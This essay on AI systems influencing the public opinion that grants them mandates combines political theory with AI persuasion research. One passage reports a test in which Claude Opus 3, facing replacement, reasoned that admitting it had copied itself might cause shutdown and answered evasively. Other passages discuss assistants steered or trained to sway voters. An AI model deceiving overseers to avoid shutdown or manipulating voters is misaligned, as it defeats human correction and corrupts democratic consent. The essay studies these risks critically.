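# AI Systems That Shape the Public Opinion That Authorizes Them

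## What a mandate is and how an AI system could influence its own

A mandate is permission to exercise power over people, given by those people through a vote or an organised deliberation. An authorization is the act that gives this permission, such as an election, a referendum or a public consultation. Until recently only people sought mandates, as candidates, parties or governments. But an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can draft a budget could also carry one out, and a public may have to decide whether to let it. The permission would go to the system or to its operator, meaning the company, government or campaign that runs the system and decides what to use it for.

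The same public now gets some of its explanations and advice from AI systems, and some of that may come from the operator that wants the permission. At least 700 million people use a leading AI system every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. So the opinions that voters express about an AI system may partly be the product of that system or its operator. Circularity means that those who receive a mandate produced the opinions that gave it.

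### Why anyone needs a mandate

Acting on people, unlike leaving them alone, usually requires their permission, even when it is for their own good. This is why a government with an excellent plan still has to ask for votes. The classic argument comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Locke starts from people who are equally free, none of them subject to another's will, and concludes that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it.

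The contemporary philosopher John Simmons argues that states are justified if life with them is morally better than life without them, but that a particular state has the right to command particular people only if they have actually consented. The argument applies to an AI administrator with little change. Proof that it would spend public money better is a good reason to want it, but does not give it permission to govern.

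Other accounts of legitimacy do not require an actual vote. Joseph Raz held that one party normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying the first party's directives than by relying on his own judgment. A sufficiently good AI administrator might pass that test before anyone had voted. Immanuel Kant judged a law by whether everyone *could* have consented to it. On views like these, what voters thought matters less, and so does who shaped their thinking. Circularity is most serious where a claim to power rests on consent that people actually gave, as it does after a referendum or election.

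There is also an ambiguity in the word "legitimacy". In the sociology of Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its people believe it is: they accept its commands out of respect for tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. That is a fact about belief, and a survey can measure it. In the other sense legitimacy is a right to rule, which a power may lack although everybody accepts it. The two come apart easily, and a system that is good at changing minds acts on the first of them directly. If acceptance of an AI administrator rises after a campaign, its legitimacy in Weber's sense has risen too, and whether it has any right to rule remains an open question. (Political theorists worried about powers that produce their own acceptance long before there were chatbots.)

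### Votes and deliberations

Mandates can be electoral or deliberative. Electoral mandates come from elections, in which voters choose who will decide, and referendums, in which they decide a question themselves. Deliberative mandates come from consultations, which collect comments from anyone who chooses to respond, and citizens' panels, in which a small group of residents, often chosen by lot, hears evidence, discusses it and makes a recommendation. According to the theory behind deliberative mandates, a decision is legitimate only if everyone concerned had an equal chance to take part in making it, whether or not they all agree with the result.

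The two routes are open to influence at different points. An operator has to reach thousands of people to swing a referendum, but writing the briefing papers may be enough to swing a panel of fifty. In a consultation with ten thousand comments, much depends on who summarises them. AI systems can write the briefing papers and summarise the comments without addressing the public.

The routes also operate alongside representative government. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2019) recommended that referendums stay embedded in representative democracy and that governments not use them to override parliament or bypass normal checks and balances. Even a genuine Yes vote can be a poor way to grant a power that a parliament would have granted only with conditions.

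### A referendum in an invented region

The government of an imaginary region with 100,000 voters is holding a referendum on its proposal to let an AI system move money between hospitals and housing without approval for each transfer. Before the campaign, support stands at 46 percent. The vendor that makes the system would also run it. The vendor also makes a chat assistant that many of the region's voters already use for letters and homework, and they will now ask it about the referendum.

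Suppose everybody votes and a simple majority decides. With 46,000 people initially in favor and 54,000 opposed, the proposal passes if 4,001 opponents, about 7.4 percent, change their minds. If half the voters use the assistant, and its users start out divided like everyone else, the vendor can reach 27,000 opponents through it and needs to persuade roughly 15 percent of them. Whether an assistant could do this is an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues found many laboratory studies in which conversations with AI systems changed people's beliefs, but little systematic evidence of how well this works outside the laboratory.

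The words "without asking each time" make the AI system on this ballot what political theorists call a trustee, who follows his own understanding of what is best, rather than a delegate, who does what the voters prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives Edmund Burke as the standard source for the trustee view. Burke held that once Bristol elects a member, he is a member of Parliament and no longer a member for Bristol. If the system had to put every transfer to the voters, it would be a delegate, and they could compare what it did with what they wanted. Instead, voters give it permission once, in advance, for transfers that nobody has thought of yet, so its mandate depends almost entirely on how people came to vote as they did on one day.

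After that day, accountability remains. The theorist Hanna Pitkin called accountability and authorization together the formal side of representation. Voters who regret their choice can try to reverse it, but they will also ask the vendor's assistant some of their questions about doing so.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is deliberately changing someone's opinion through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing a person's judgment. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with "rational persuasion", in which honest argument leads people to beliefs that they authentically endorse, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

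Philosophers have three main accounts of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys. One is that manipulation bypasses reason. In an influential version by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers an assistant that quietly puts the favourable facts first whenever a sceptic asks. It leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which most people call manipulative, because the victim notices them.

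Another account defines manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted fear or a bad reason. This covers an assistant that exaggerates the savings, but it does not easily cover emotional blackmail, where the threat may be real. A third account defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as an answer implying that the user's friends would think less of a No voter. This covers nagging and emotional blackmail but misses deception that involves no pressure. Counting anything that fits at least one of the accounts as manipulation covers most cases, but it no longer explains what they have in common.

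So the same conversation can count as manipulation under one account of manipulation and not under another. The hardest case is an assistant that says only true things but chooses which ones to say. Something has to come first in any answer, and defenders of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice appears, meant to steer the chooser) have argued that choosing the order deliberately is therefore not manipulation. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the example of a man on a packed subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers, and who uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. That some bumping was inevitable does not excuse the shove. This reply seems right about a vendor who picks the order with the vote in mind, but it applies less well to an order that nobody picked.

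Medicine gives the clearest example of why the line matters for mandates. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent, and if a vote is a form of consent, a manipulated vote gives weaker permission or none. But if the vendor's assistant gives accurate and balanced answers, clearly marked as the vendor's, and reading them changes the minds of 4,001 opponents, that isn't manipulation on any account above. The party that gains the power still produced the opinions that conferred it, as every successful candidate does. Circularity is therefore broader than manipulation, and a mandate can be circular even if nobody was tricked or pushed.

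### The loop

Four steps make up the loop.

1. Influence on opinion. Voters ask the assistant whether the proposal is safe, and some come away more favourable than before.
2. Expression of opinion. They vote, answer a survey or write to a consultation. Counterfeit support, meaning comments, signatures, accounts or survey answers that pass for the views of real people and are not, also comes in here.
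3. Authorization. Officials count the votes, Yes wins, and the system has its mandate.
4. Action that adds to later influence. The system moves the money. Clinics and housing offices come to depend on it, its own records become the main evidence of how well it does, and the vendor has more income and probably more users when the next vote comes round.

The fourth step makes this a loop rather than a single well-run campaign, which ends on polling day. The winner of the first vote enters the second with more means of influence than it had before, and the second vote may be the one meant to correct the first.

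An older scheme covers most of these points. In *The Menu of Manipulation*, a paper on regimes that hold elections without being democracies, Schedler (2002) described an election as a chain of seven links, including the formation of preferences, their expression, their aggregation into a result and the consequences. He held that a gross break in any one link voids the rest, comparing it to "multiplication by zero, rather than addition". He also held that people who vote on induced preferences are no freer than people who choose from a rigged list of candidates.

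Schedler's examples of how rulers break that link are repression and unequal access to money and the media. The vendor needs neither. Opponents of the proposal can freely hold meetings, publish and buy advertising, and a voter may still put most of her questions to a single interested party. So the region could satisfy Schedler's requirement that voters have access to plural sources and still have a problem with how voters use those sources. His chain also ends once the winners have exercised their powers, the point at which the fourth step leads back to the first.

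### Three ways it can happen

The simplest way for an AI system to influence its own mandate is for its operator to make it do so deliberately. The vendor instructs its assistant to speak well of the proposal, or to bring it up unasked, because the vendor would profit from a Yes vote. Many companies have already begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations, according to Bengio and colleagues. People have also tried to use AI systems to change others' political opinions. A deliberate effort leaves evidence, such as the instructions to the assistant, and someone can be held responsible for it.

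An AI system can also influence its own mandate without anyone deciding that it should. Developers commonly train chat systems on human ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. If users prefer to hear that the technology they rely on is in good hands, the assistant will drift towards telling them so, whether or not there is a referendum. Because nobody intends this effect, it is strictly speaking influence rather than persuasion. Bengio and colleagues are right to be cautious in saying that such training "may" reward models for manipulating users. They have firmer evidence for a related effect, since several studies, none of them about a vote, have found that AI products optimised for engagement can reinforce users' harmful beliefs.

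The remaining possibility is that a system pursues authority for its own ends, meaning that its behaviour steers towards a goal no operator set and a mandate would help it reach that goal. The evidence for this is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues discuss manipulation as something that could help AI systems escape human oversight, and they reproduce a test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 3. Researchers told the model to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it was about to be replaced. When asked how a copy of it had ended up on another server, it reasoned in writing that admitting the act might lead to a shutdown, then gave an evasive reply. The test shows that a model can deceive strategically under that instruction, but it does not show that a system would seek a mandate without being told to.

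These cases can overlap. If the vendor discovers that training has made its assistant favor the vendor's own proposal, and leaves it that way until after the referendum, a bias that began by accident has become deliberate. All three cases look alike to the voter, because the assistant's answer may be word for word the same. They differ in who could have prevented the influence and where an investigator would have to look.

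All three also differ from vote-counting fraud, and European standards already treat the two subjects separately. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, devotes one section of its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) to voters' freedom to form an opinion, including the neutrality of the authorities during the campaign. A separate section, on voters' freedom to express their wishes and on fraud, sets rules for polling stations, postal ballots and electronic voting. An operator could influence opinion without breaking any rule in that second section. If the region's proposal passed by 50,001 votes to 49,999, every recount would find the same number of real people on each side.

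## The older problem of power that produces its own acceptance

Political theorists have argued about power that produces its own acceptance since at least the eighteenth century. They wrote about founders of states, party politicians, corporations and schools, but much of what they said applies to the operator of an AI system with few changes. The main exception is a principle of the philosopher Bernard Williams, which fits this case badly even though it looks as if he wrote it for the purpose.

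### Laws for a people not yet ready for them

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argued that people who must obey the laws ought to be their authors, but he doubted that they could draft them. Because a multitude "often does not know what it wills", he thought a people needs a lawgiver, an outsider of unusual wisdom who writes the laws and submits them to the people for approval.

Rousseau argued that good laws demand sacrifices, but people see the point of those sacrifices only after good laws have given them some public spirit. To vote sensibly on its first laws, a new people would have to be "before law what they should become by means of law". The lawgiver can't force them, because only the people can make law, and can't reason with them, because they lack the outlook his reasons appeal to. He therefore has to persuade them "without convincing". Rousseau thought that founders had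 always used religion to do this. They credited the gods with their own ideas, and the people obeyed.

On at least one account of manipulation that philosophers defend, this is trickery. Rousseau acknowledged that anyone can carve tablets, bribe an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear. He thought that impostors give themselves away because their work soon collapses, while a wise founder's work lasts. That is a poor test for a mandate, because the result comes only generations later, and an institution that shapes its citizens may last only because it shapes them.

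Rousseau also had two safeguards, which are more useful. The first is that the lawgiver must not rule. Lycurgus gave up the throne before he gave Sparta its laws, many Greek towns brought in foreigners to write theirs, and Rome came close to ruin when it put lawmaking and command in the same hands. The second is that nothing becomes law until the people have voted on it freely.

The invented region holds a referendum on its AI administrator, but it doesn't separate those who persuade from those who govern, since the vendor whose assistant explains the proposal would also run the system. The vote can't make up for this because it comes after the persuasion, and people who believe the oracle will freely vote for what it recommends. Separation reduces the motive to mislead, because a lawgiver who will hold no office has less to gain from it, though he may still be vain or wrong.

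Rousseau wanted his lawgiver to understand all human passions and feel none of them, and he concluded that "it would take gods to give men laws". Somebody is bound to propose an AI system for the role. But Rousseau also held that whoever makes the laws should not govern, and that rule would exclude both the system and its operator from governing.

### A manufactured will

Rousseau assumed that a people has a real will, which someone can help it see. The economist Joseph Schumpeter (2006), in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in 1942, thought that a people has little such will on most national questions.

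Schumpeter argued that people judge a matter better the closer it is to their own experience. Advertising may have helped to create the desire for shoes, but people wear the shoes, and experience corrects many of their mistaken ideas about them. Local politics is further from daily experience, though a grocer can still have a sensible view on street cleaning. In national and foreign affairs, hardly anything corrects a mistaken opinion. Schumpeter remarked that the typical citizen puts more disciplined effort into bridge than into politics, because bridge has fixed rules and players suffer at once for their mistakes.

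Groups with something to gain can create public opinion where experience doesn't correct it. The popular will is then "the product and not the motive power of the political process". These groups use the methods of advertisers but have an advantage over them, because the public can seldom try out a major political decision with little at stake. Smokers try the cigarettes they buy, so a pretty face on a poster can't sell a bad cigarette forever.

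The region's proposal falls somewhere in the middle of this scale. Anyone who has waited for a hospital bed knows something about hospitals, but no voter has lived under a system that moves public money without approval for each transfer. A trial in one town would give people some experience to judge by, but less if most of what they learned about it came from the system's own records.

Schumpeter conceded in a footnote that his distinction between genuine and manufactured will "is a difficult one", because genuine wishes are themselves the result of past influences, including propaganda. He relied on common sense to tell the two apart. The concession is larger than he made it sound. A woman who took her view of the health service from a newspaper at twenty, and still holds it at fifty after many visits to hospital, surely holds it as her own. The difference is that she has since had many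 chances to find out if she was wrong. If those chances make a will genuine, the source of an opinion matters less than whether anything could have corrected it.

Schumpeter still saw a point in elections. He redefined democracy as a competition in which would-be leaders struggle for people's votes. By that definition, public support that a leader has manufactured counts as much as any other support, provided that rivals were free to manufacture opposition.

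The American political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that the competition was even. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he used the word "circularity" for a democracy in which citizens ask for what elites already wish to give them. The book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books in 1978 explained the mechanism. Corporations pay for political campaigns, advertising and educational material on a scale that labour unions cannot match, this spending shapes what voters want, and the voters then shape policy. (Mobil Oil disliked the book enough to buy an advertisement in *The New York Times* attacking it.)

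Lindblom also described how business can hold power without persuading anyone. Governments need firms to invest, so they grant subsidies, tariffs and tax rebates, and firms can threaten to perform badly without them. Something similar could happen in the region once clinics and housing offices depend on the AI system. Voters might then keep it for the good reason that removing it would close wards for a month. That reason would result from the system's own power, even though nobody would have deceived them.

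It isn't clear how fully power can produce its own acceptance. Lindblom and his fellow political scientist Robert Dahl had complained of the American public's "irrational commitment" to private ownership. In *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), a critique of both men based on Marxist class analysis, the political scientist John Manley replied that this blamed the victims of those who promoted the commitment, and that neither major party had ever offered voters a choice between capitalism and socialism. Manley saw public opinion as mostly an effect of who owns what. But he also cited a well-known survey that found ordinary Americans more favourable to economic equality than elites were, which is hard to explain if elites simply produce what the public thinks. Lindblom's reviewer also believed that the old deference to business was failing by the late 1970s.

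So circularity comes in degrees, partly because "business" consists of many firms whose executives disagree. The vendor in the region is a single firm, and its assistant answers every user from the same training and, if the vendor chooses, the same instructions. That channel therefore lacks the disagreement that weakened the circularity Lindblom described.

### Williams's critical theory principle

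Bernard Williams turned the complaint into a rule about which acceptance counts. He called it the critical theory principle, after the tradition of social criticism that looks for power behind apparently free beliefs. Acceptance of a justification for power, he wrote, "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that the justification is supposed to support (quoted in Aytac 2022, *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*).

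His argument for it can be set out in steps.

1. A state that uses force on people owes each of them a justification of its power that they can accept. Without one, its rule is no different from a tyrant's. Williams called this the Basic Legitimation Demand.
2. People's acceptance shows that the state has met the demand only if they have reasons of their own for accepting.
3. Suppose that the state's power is the sole cause of their acceptance, because the state trained them from childhood to trust it. Their only ground for trusting the state is then what the state taught them.
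4. That ground is worthless, because the state had a motive to teach them the same thing whether or not it was true.
5. If they discovered where their acceptance came from, they would have no reason left to go on accepting.
6. Their acceptance therefore does not show that the state has met the demand.

Williams added to the principle the question of whether the subjects would still accept their rulers if the rulers had no force to use on them. This differs from step 5, which concerns what people would think if they learned how they came to hold their belief, and the two can give opposite answers.

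Suppose a voter in the region opposed the proposal until the vendor's assistant showed her how many hospital beds stood empty. She would have voted No without the assistant, so a question modelled on Williams's, with the assistant in place of force, counts against her Yes. Then she learns that the vendor wrote the assistant's instructions, checks the figures against the hospitals' published accounts and finds them correct. She now has a reason of her own, so her Yes survives step 5. Step 5 seems to give the better answer, since people don't normally reject a true belief because of who first told them.

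The political theorist Glen Newey made a similar point about schools in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops* (2019). The state compels children to attend and decides what they learn, yet nobody thinks this invalidates Boyle's law. Newey accepted that consent to a regime may be a mere "artefact of power", but objected that we cannot tell when it is by asking the counterfactual question.

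One way to judge whether a citizen indoctrinated by a regime as a child genuinely consents to it is to ask whether she would accept it without the indoctrination. The answer depends on which version of her life without indoctrination we choose, because she rejects the regime in some and accepts it in others. The usual proposal is to choose the version most like the actual world, but Newey doubted that anyone could make "most like" precise enough. Asking what a reasonable and well-informed citizen would accept is no better, because reasonable people disagree, and whoever describes the imaginary citizen thereby decides what she would accept. Newey thought that in practice people judge whether consent was genuine by the politics they already hold.

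This is a serious objection to judging whole regimes, because taking away a person's schooling changes nearly everything about her. It has less force against judging a referendum campaign. "How would people have voted if the vendor's assistant had declined to discuss the proposal for six weeks?" is a fairly definite question, even if nobody can answer it exactly. It becomes less definite as people use the assistant for everything, because the assistant then influences their votes in ways other than what it told them about the proposal. Someone it helped with homework at fourteen and with a first job application at twenty is in much the same position as Newey's schoolchild.

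### Belief and domination

Aytac objects to Williams's critical theory principle for a different reason. Williams was a political realist who wanted a theory of legitimate power that started from the nature of politics instead of taking its standards from morality. He began by distinguishing ruling people from merely dominating them by force or threats, and he meant the principle to expose subtler kinds of domination. Aytac argues that it instead tests whether people's beliefs have a sound basis, and that a belief can have a bad basis even if no one has dominated the believer.

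Aytac's example is a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This makes the rest of the population, the insiders, feel loyal to her, and out of loyalty they accept whatever justification she gives for her power. Her power alone causes their acceptance, so that acceptance fails Williams's principle. Yet she has not coerced the insiders. Aytac compares them to a citizen who feels safer after a police officer arrests a violent man, and who then grows careless about other dangers. The officer's power influenced the citizen and gave her an unwarranted belief, but the officer coerced only the man.

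One might answer that the ruler did deprive the insiders of the ability to judge her without bias. Aytac replies that deprivation, in the political sense, requires an imbalance. An indoctrinator knows what he is hiding, whereas this ruler probably shares the insiders' bias. Aytac therefore proposes that acceptance of a ruler's power does not count if that power alone produced the acceptance *and* the ruler exercises it, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it.

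Neither version covers the region's referendum. Before the vote, the vendor can't force anyone to do anything, and people use its assistant because it writes good letters. The referendum is about giving the vendor power to move public money, and a power it doesn't have yet cannot have produced anyone's acceptance. Aytac counts manipulation as indirect coercion, but in his example a state first uses force to silence other media, and the vendor has silenced nobody. He also requires that domination be traceable to somebody's intention, which excludes an assistant that training has made favourable to the proposal without anyone wanting it.

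By the second vote, however, clinics depend on the system and voters depend on its records, so the power up for approval helps produce that approval. Williams's principle starts to apply at about the point when the mandate has become hard to take back.

The principle would need two changes to cover the first vote. It would have to drop the word "coercive" and refer to the same *party* instead of the same power, so that acceptance does not count if the party that stands to gain from it produced it. Step 4 still holds after both changes, because the vendor has a motive to recommend the proposal whether or not it is a good one. But the new version rules out too much, since every winning candidate stood to gain from opinions that he helped to produce.

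The word "sole" in Williams's principle exempts the candidate, whose voters also heard his opponents. It also exempts the vendor, because few people in the region will have consulted only the assistant. The hard cases are those in which power plays some part in forming an opinion but is not its only cause, and the principle does not specify how large a part is too large. More recent proposals for conditions on an independent mandate are partly attempts to answer that question.

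Aytac seems right that the principle is about belief. That may be a defect in a theory of state domination, but it is an advantage when judging a mandate. A government that points to a referendum as permission is using people's expressed opinions as evidence of what they have agreed to, so it matters whether those opinions had a sound basis.

### Representatives who form their own constituencies

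Some theorists of representation would reject the search for opinions that power has not touched. On the view they call constructivist, groups with settled wishes do not exist before somebody represents them. Michael Saward describes representation as a series of claims. Somebody who says "I speak for these people" also describes who they are and what they want, and the people may accept or refuse that description. Lisa Disch similarly argues that constituencies form through the efforts of those who mobilise them.

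In the region, a man waiting for a knee operation and a family waiting for a dry flat may never have thought they had anything in common. Then a campaigner starts talking about "the waiting lists", and within a month 20,000 people on those lists have a grievance and a view about the referendum. Their troubles were already real, but the campaigner helped make them a constituency. Trade unions and national movements formed in much the same way, and it would be absurd to say they represented nobody.

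Jane Mansbridge reached a related conclusion from the behaviour of elected politicians. A representative who wants to keep her seat has to please voters at the next election, whose opinions may have changed since the last one, and she has several years to change their minds. Mansbridge therefore asked whether the representative had educated or manipulated voters in the meantime, rather than whether her votes matched what they originally wanted.

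If these theorists are right, no mandate has ever rested on opinions formed before interested parties influenced them, so a mandate cannot depend on meeting that standard. Schumpeter's footnote points the same way. Some ways of forming a constituency may still be better than others, and constructivists generally don't deny this, but they need a way to distinguish the union organiser from the propagandist.

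Mansbridge's distinction between education and manipulation is one possible test of when shaping opinion is acceptable, but it depends on where manipulation begins, which is disputed. The other possibility, closer to Saward and Disch, is contest, which allows shaping opinion as long as rivals can challenge the claim and the people it describes can reject it with some effect. This resembles Schumpeter's competition, except that the people described can answer back as well as vote. It also gives a clearer answer than Aytac's test on the ruler with her insiders, because the ruler built their loyalty on the treatment of people who had no effective way to object.

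The vendor's assistant does worse on this test than on Williams's. A campaign poster is public, so opponents can read it, mock it and print a reply, and the people on the waiting lists can complain that nobody asked them. An assistant makes its case to each person in private and in different words. It may tell the man with the bad knee one thing about the waiting lists and the family in the damp flat another. Rivals can't rebut claims they never see, and neither the man nor the family can tell whether the other heard something different unless they make the effort to compare answers. On the constructivist view, the objection to the vendor is that it forms opinions where nobody can contest them, even if every answer was accurate.

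The standard of contest also has a weakness, because people have to notice that a claim is open to challenge before they can challenge it, and a sufficiently trusted assistant influences whether they notice. A voter who asks the assistant whether there are serious objections to the proposal is relying on its vendor to present the opposition's case.

### Why surveys of belief cannot detect the problem

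Legitimacy in Weber's sense is a fact about what people believe, and a sociologist needs nothing more to predict whether they will obey an AI administrator. But a survey of those beliefs does not prove that the administrator has permission to govern.

Suppose 58 percent of people in each of two regions accept the AI administrator. In the northern region, support grew over a year of public hearings, rival studies and a trial in two towns. In the southern region, it grew over six weeks in which most people put their questions to the vendor's assistant. Interviewers get the same answers in both regions, down to the reasons people give. Anyone who judges legitimacy by present beliefs alone has to reach the same verdict on both, because the regions differ only in how that support formed. If the southern vendor now improves its assistant and support rises to 65 percent, the south will count as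 more legitimate by that standard.

Longer questionnaires that ask people whether they made up their own minds don't help, because the same assistant may have shaped their answers. Asking whether the justification fits the community's values fails for the same reason. Williams required a justification to "make sense" to people given what they already think, but if six weeks with the assistant have persuaded people in the south that the purpose of government is speed, a system that moves money without asking will make sense to them. As Aytac notes, Williams himself held in *Truth and Truthfulness* that comparing a justification with people's current beliefs is not an adequate test, which is why his theory also needed the critical theory principle.

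Step 5 of his argument suggests a better survey, which would tell people how they came by their opinion and then ask them again. But someone would first have to find out how they came by it, and in the south the best record of what the assistant told them is probably on the vendor's servers.

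## How far conversations with AI change political opinions

The vendor in the invented region needs its assistant to change the minds of roughly 15 percent of the opponents who use it. In experiments, a single conversation with an AI system has often changed a larger share than that. But the participants were paid to take part, most voters never have such a conversation, and most of the effect wears off within a year.

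### AI systems against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, preregistered all four, filing the designs and planned analyses before collecting data. They gathered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

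Three of the experiments measured opinions. Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten stances on UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that kept to a nonpolitical subject. The persuasive conversations typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human. Afterward, they rated the stance again. The researchers counted only the change beyond the control group's as the effect, because answers can shift slightly when people are asked the same question twice.

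The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were instructed to persuade by supplying information. Random laypeople provided a baseline. The other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some were the best laypeople from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The table shows each group's effect in points on the 0 to 100 scale and the AI systems' lead over that group.

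| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted people's opinions by almost 13 points on average. The gap in persuasiveness between an AI system and a world-class debater was larger than the gap between the debater and a random member of the public.

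Practice didn't close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before, a difference that could be chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over them went from 6.0 points to 4.1. The best individual human in the study still fell 4 points short of the AI average.

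The result of a referendum depends on how many people switch from No to Yes. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders. Some of these participants must have started near the middle of the scale and been easy to sway, since even a human group that shifted opinion by less than 5 points on average converted at least 24 percent.

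The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. The canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person than the control group gave, and the AI raised about 21 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a low-stakes choice, and a vote may be different.

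### Why the AI systems did better

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether this mattered, the researchers slowed some of the AI systems to the debaters' pace and limited their replies to about the same length. The lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of under 2 points either way. Because the researchers randomly assigned who talked to a slowed system, this is good evidence that the AI systems' advantage came from the speed and length of their replies.

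It is less certain why AI output persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of it. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and a slowed one about 12, and across 13 groups the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, and it doesn't fit well with the result for coached debaters, who made fewer than five claims per conversation but persuaded as well as the slowed AI systems did with 12. Either a human's claim was more persuasive than a machine's, or the debaters were doing something that counting claims doesn't capture.

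Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. Participants who heard more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

This is a difficult case for philosophers' accounts of manipulation. Suppose that the vendor's assistant answers a voter's question about hospitals with 37 true claims. It hides nothing, gives her no false beliefs and puts her under no pressure. Still, she can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. If that is why she changes her mind, the assistant has in a sense bypassed her judgment. They also give a reason to doubt this explanation. Changes of opinion that people make without much scrutiny usually fade faster than others, but the changes produced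 by AI systems did not fade faster than those produced by humans.

### Candidates, ballot measures and accuracy

The ten UK stances were on policy questions where many people have no firm view, unlike a choice between well-known candidates. Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change views of candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants talked to an AI system that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a system arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

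In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), David Rand of Cornell University, one of the researchers, said the conversations behind the American result lasted about six minutes and had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. That is less than it sounds, because the effect of a standard advertisement is tiny.

In the same paper, Lin and colleagues also had an AI system discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a case closer to the region's referendum, and found large effects on support for it. Most people in Massachusetts had presumably thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. Similarly, hardly anyone has a long-held opinion about an AI administrator for hospitals and housing, so the larger effects for the psychedelics measure are probably the better guide to the region.

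Hackenburg led an earlier and larger study in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and the researchers checked the models' claims for accuracy. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Personalising the arguments added much less. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate. The 2026 experiments, with newer models, support the earlier finding that models persuade through the information they give.

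Because of the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy, a vendor could end up with a dishonest assistant without intending to. If it trains the assistant to persuade people and measures only whether they change their minds, errors that make the assistant more persuasive will remain. A vendor that also checked the facts would presumably have to accept a somewhat less persuasive assistant.

An AI system might change someone's opinion without getting them to vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work which found that AI systems can get people to sign petitions and donate money, but that their effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated. Conversations dense with information changed opinions the most but were less effective at producing political action.

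### What remains after ten months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. Of those in the opinion experiments, 2,782 rated the same stances again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months. They had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves slightly less weight than the rest of their results.

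Two measurements can't show how an effect changed between them. An effect that mostly vanished in the first week would be of little use in a six-week campaign, while one that declined steadily until the tenth month would be almost intact on polling day. Earlier work doesn't settle this. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and that the effect had not faded two months later. But people who give up a conspiracy theory may hear little that revives it, whereas voters keep hearing about taxes and hospitals from all sides.

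Because these changes in opinion fade, a vendor has less to gain from conversations held long before a vote, which is why some proposals call for a waiting period between campaign and ballot. But the authorization remains after the opinions that produced it fade. If the vendor's assistant persuades enough opponents in the last two weeks before the vote, most of them may have gone back to No by the following summer, and the system will still have its mandate.

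### How many voters have such conversations

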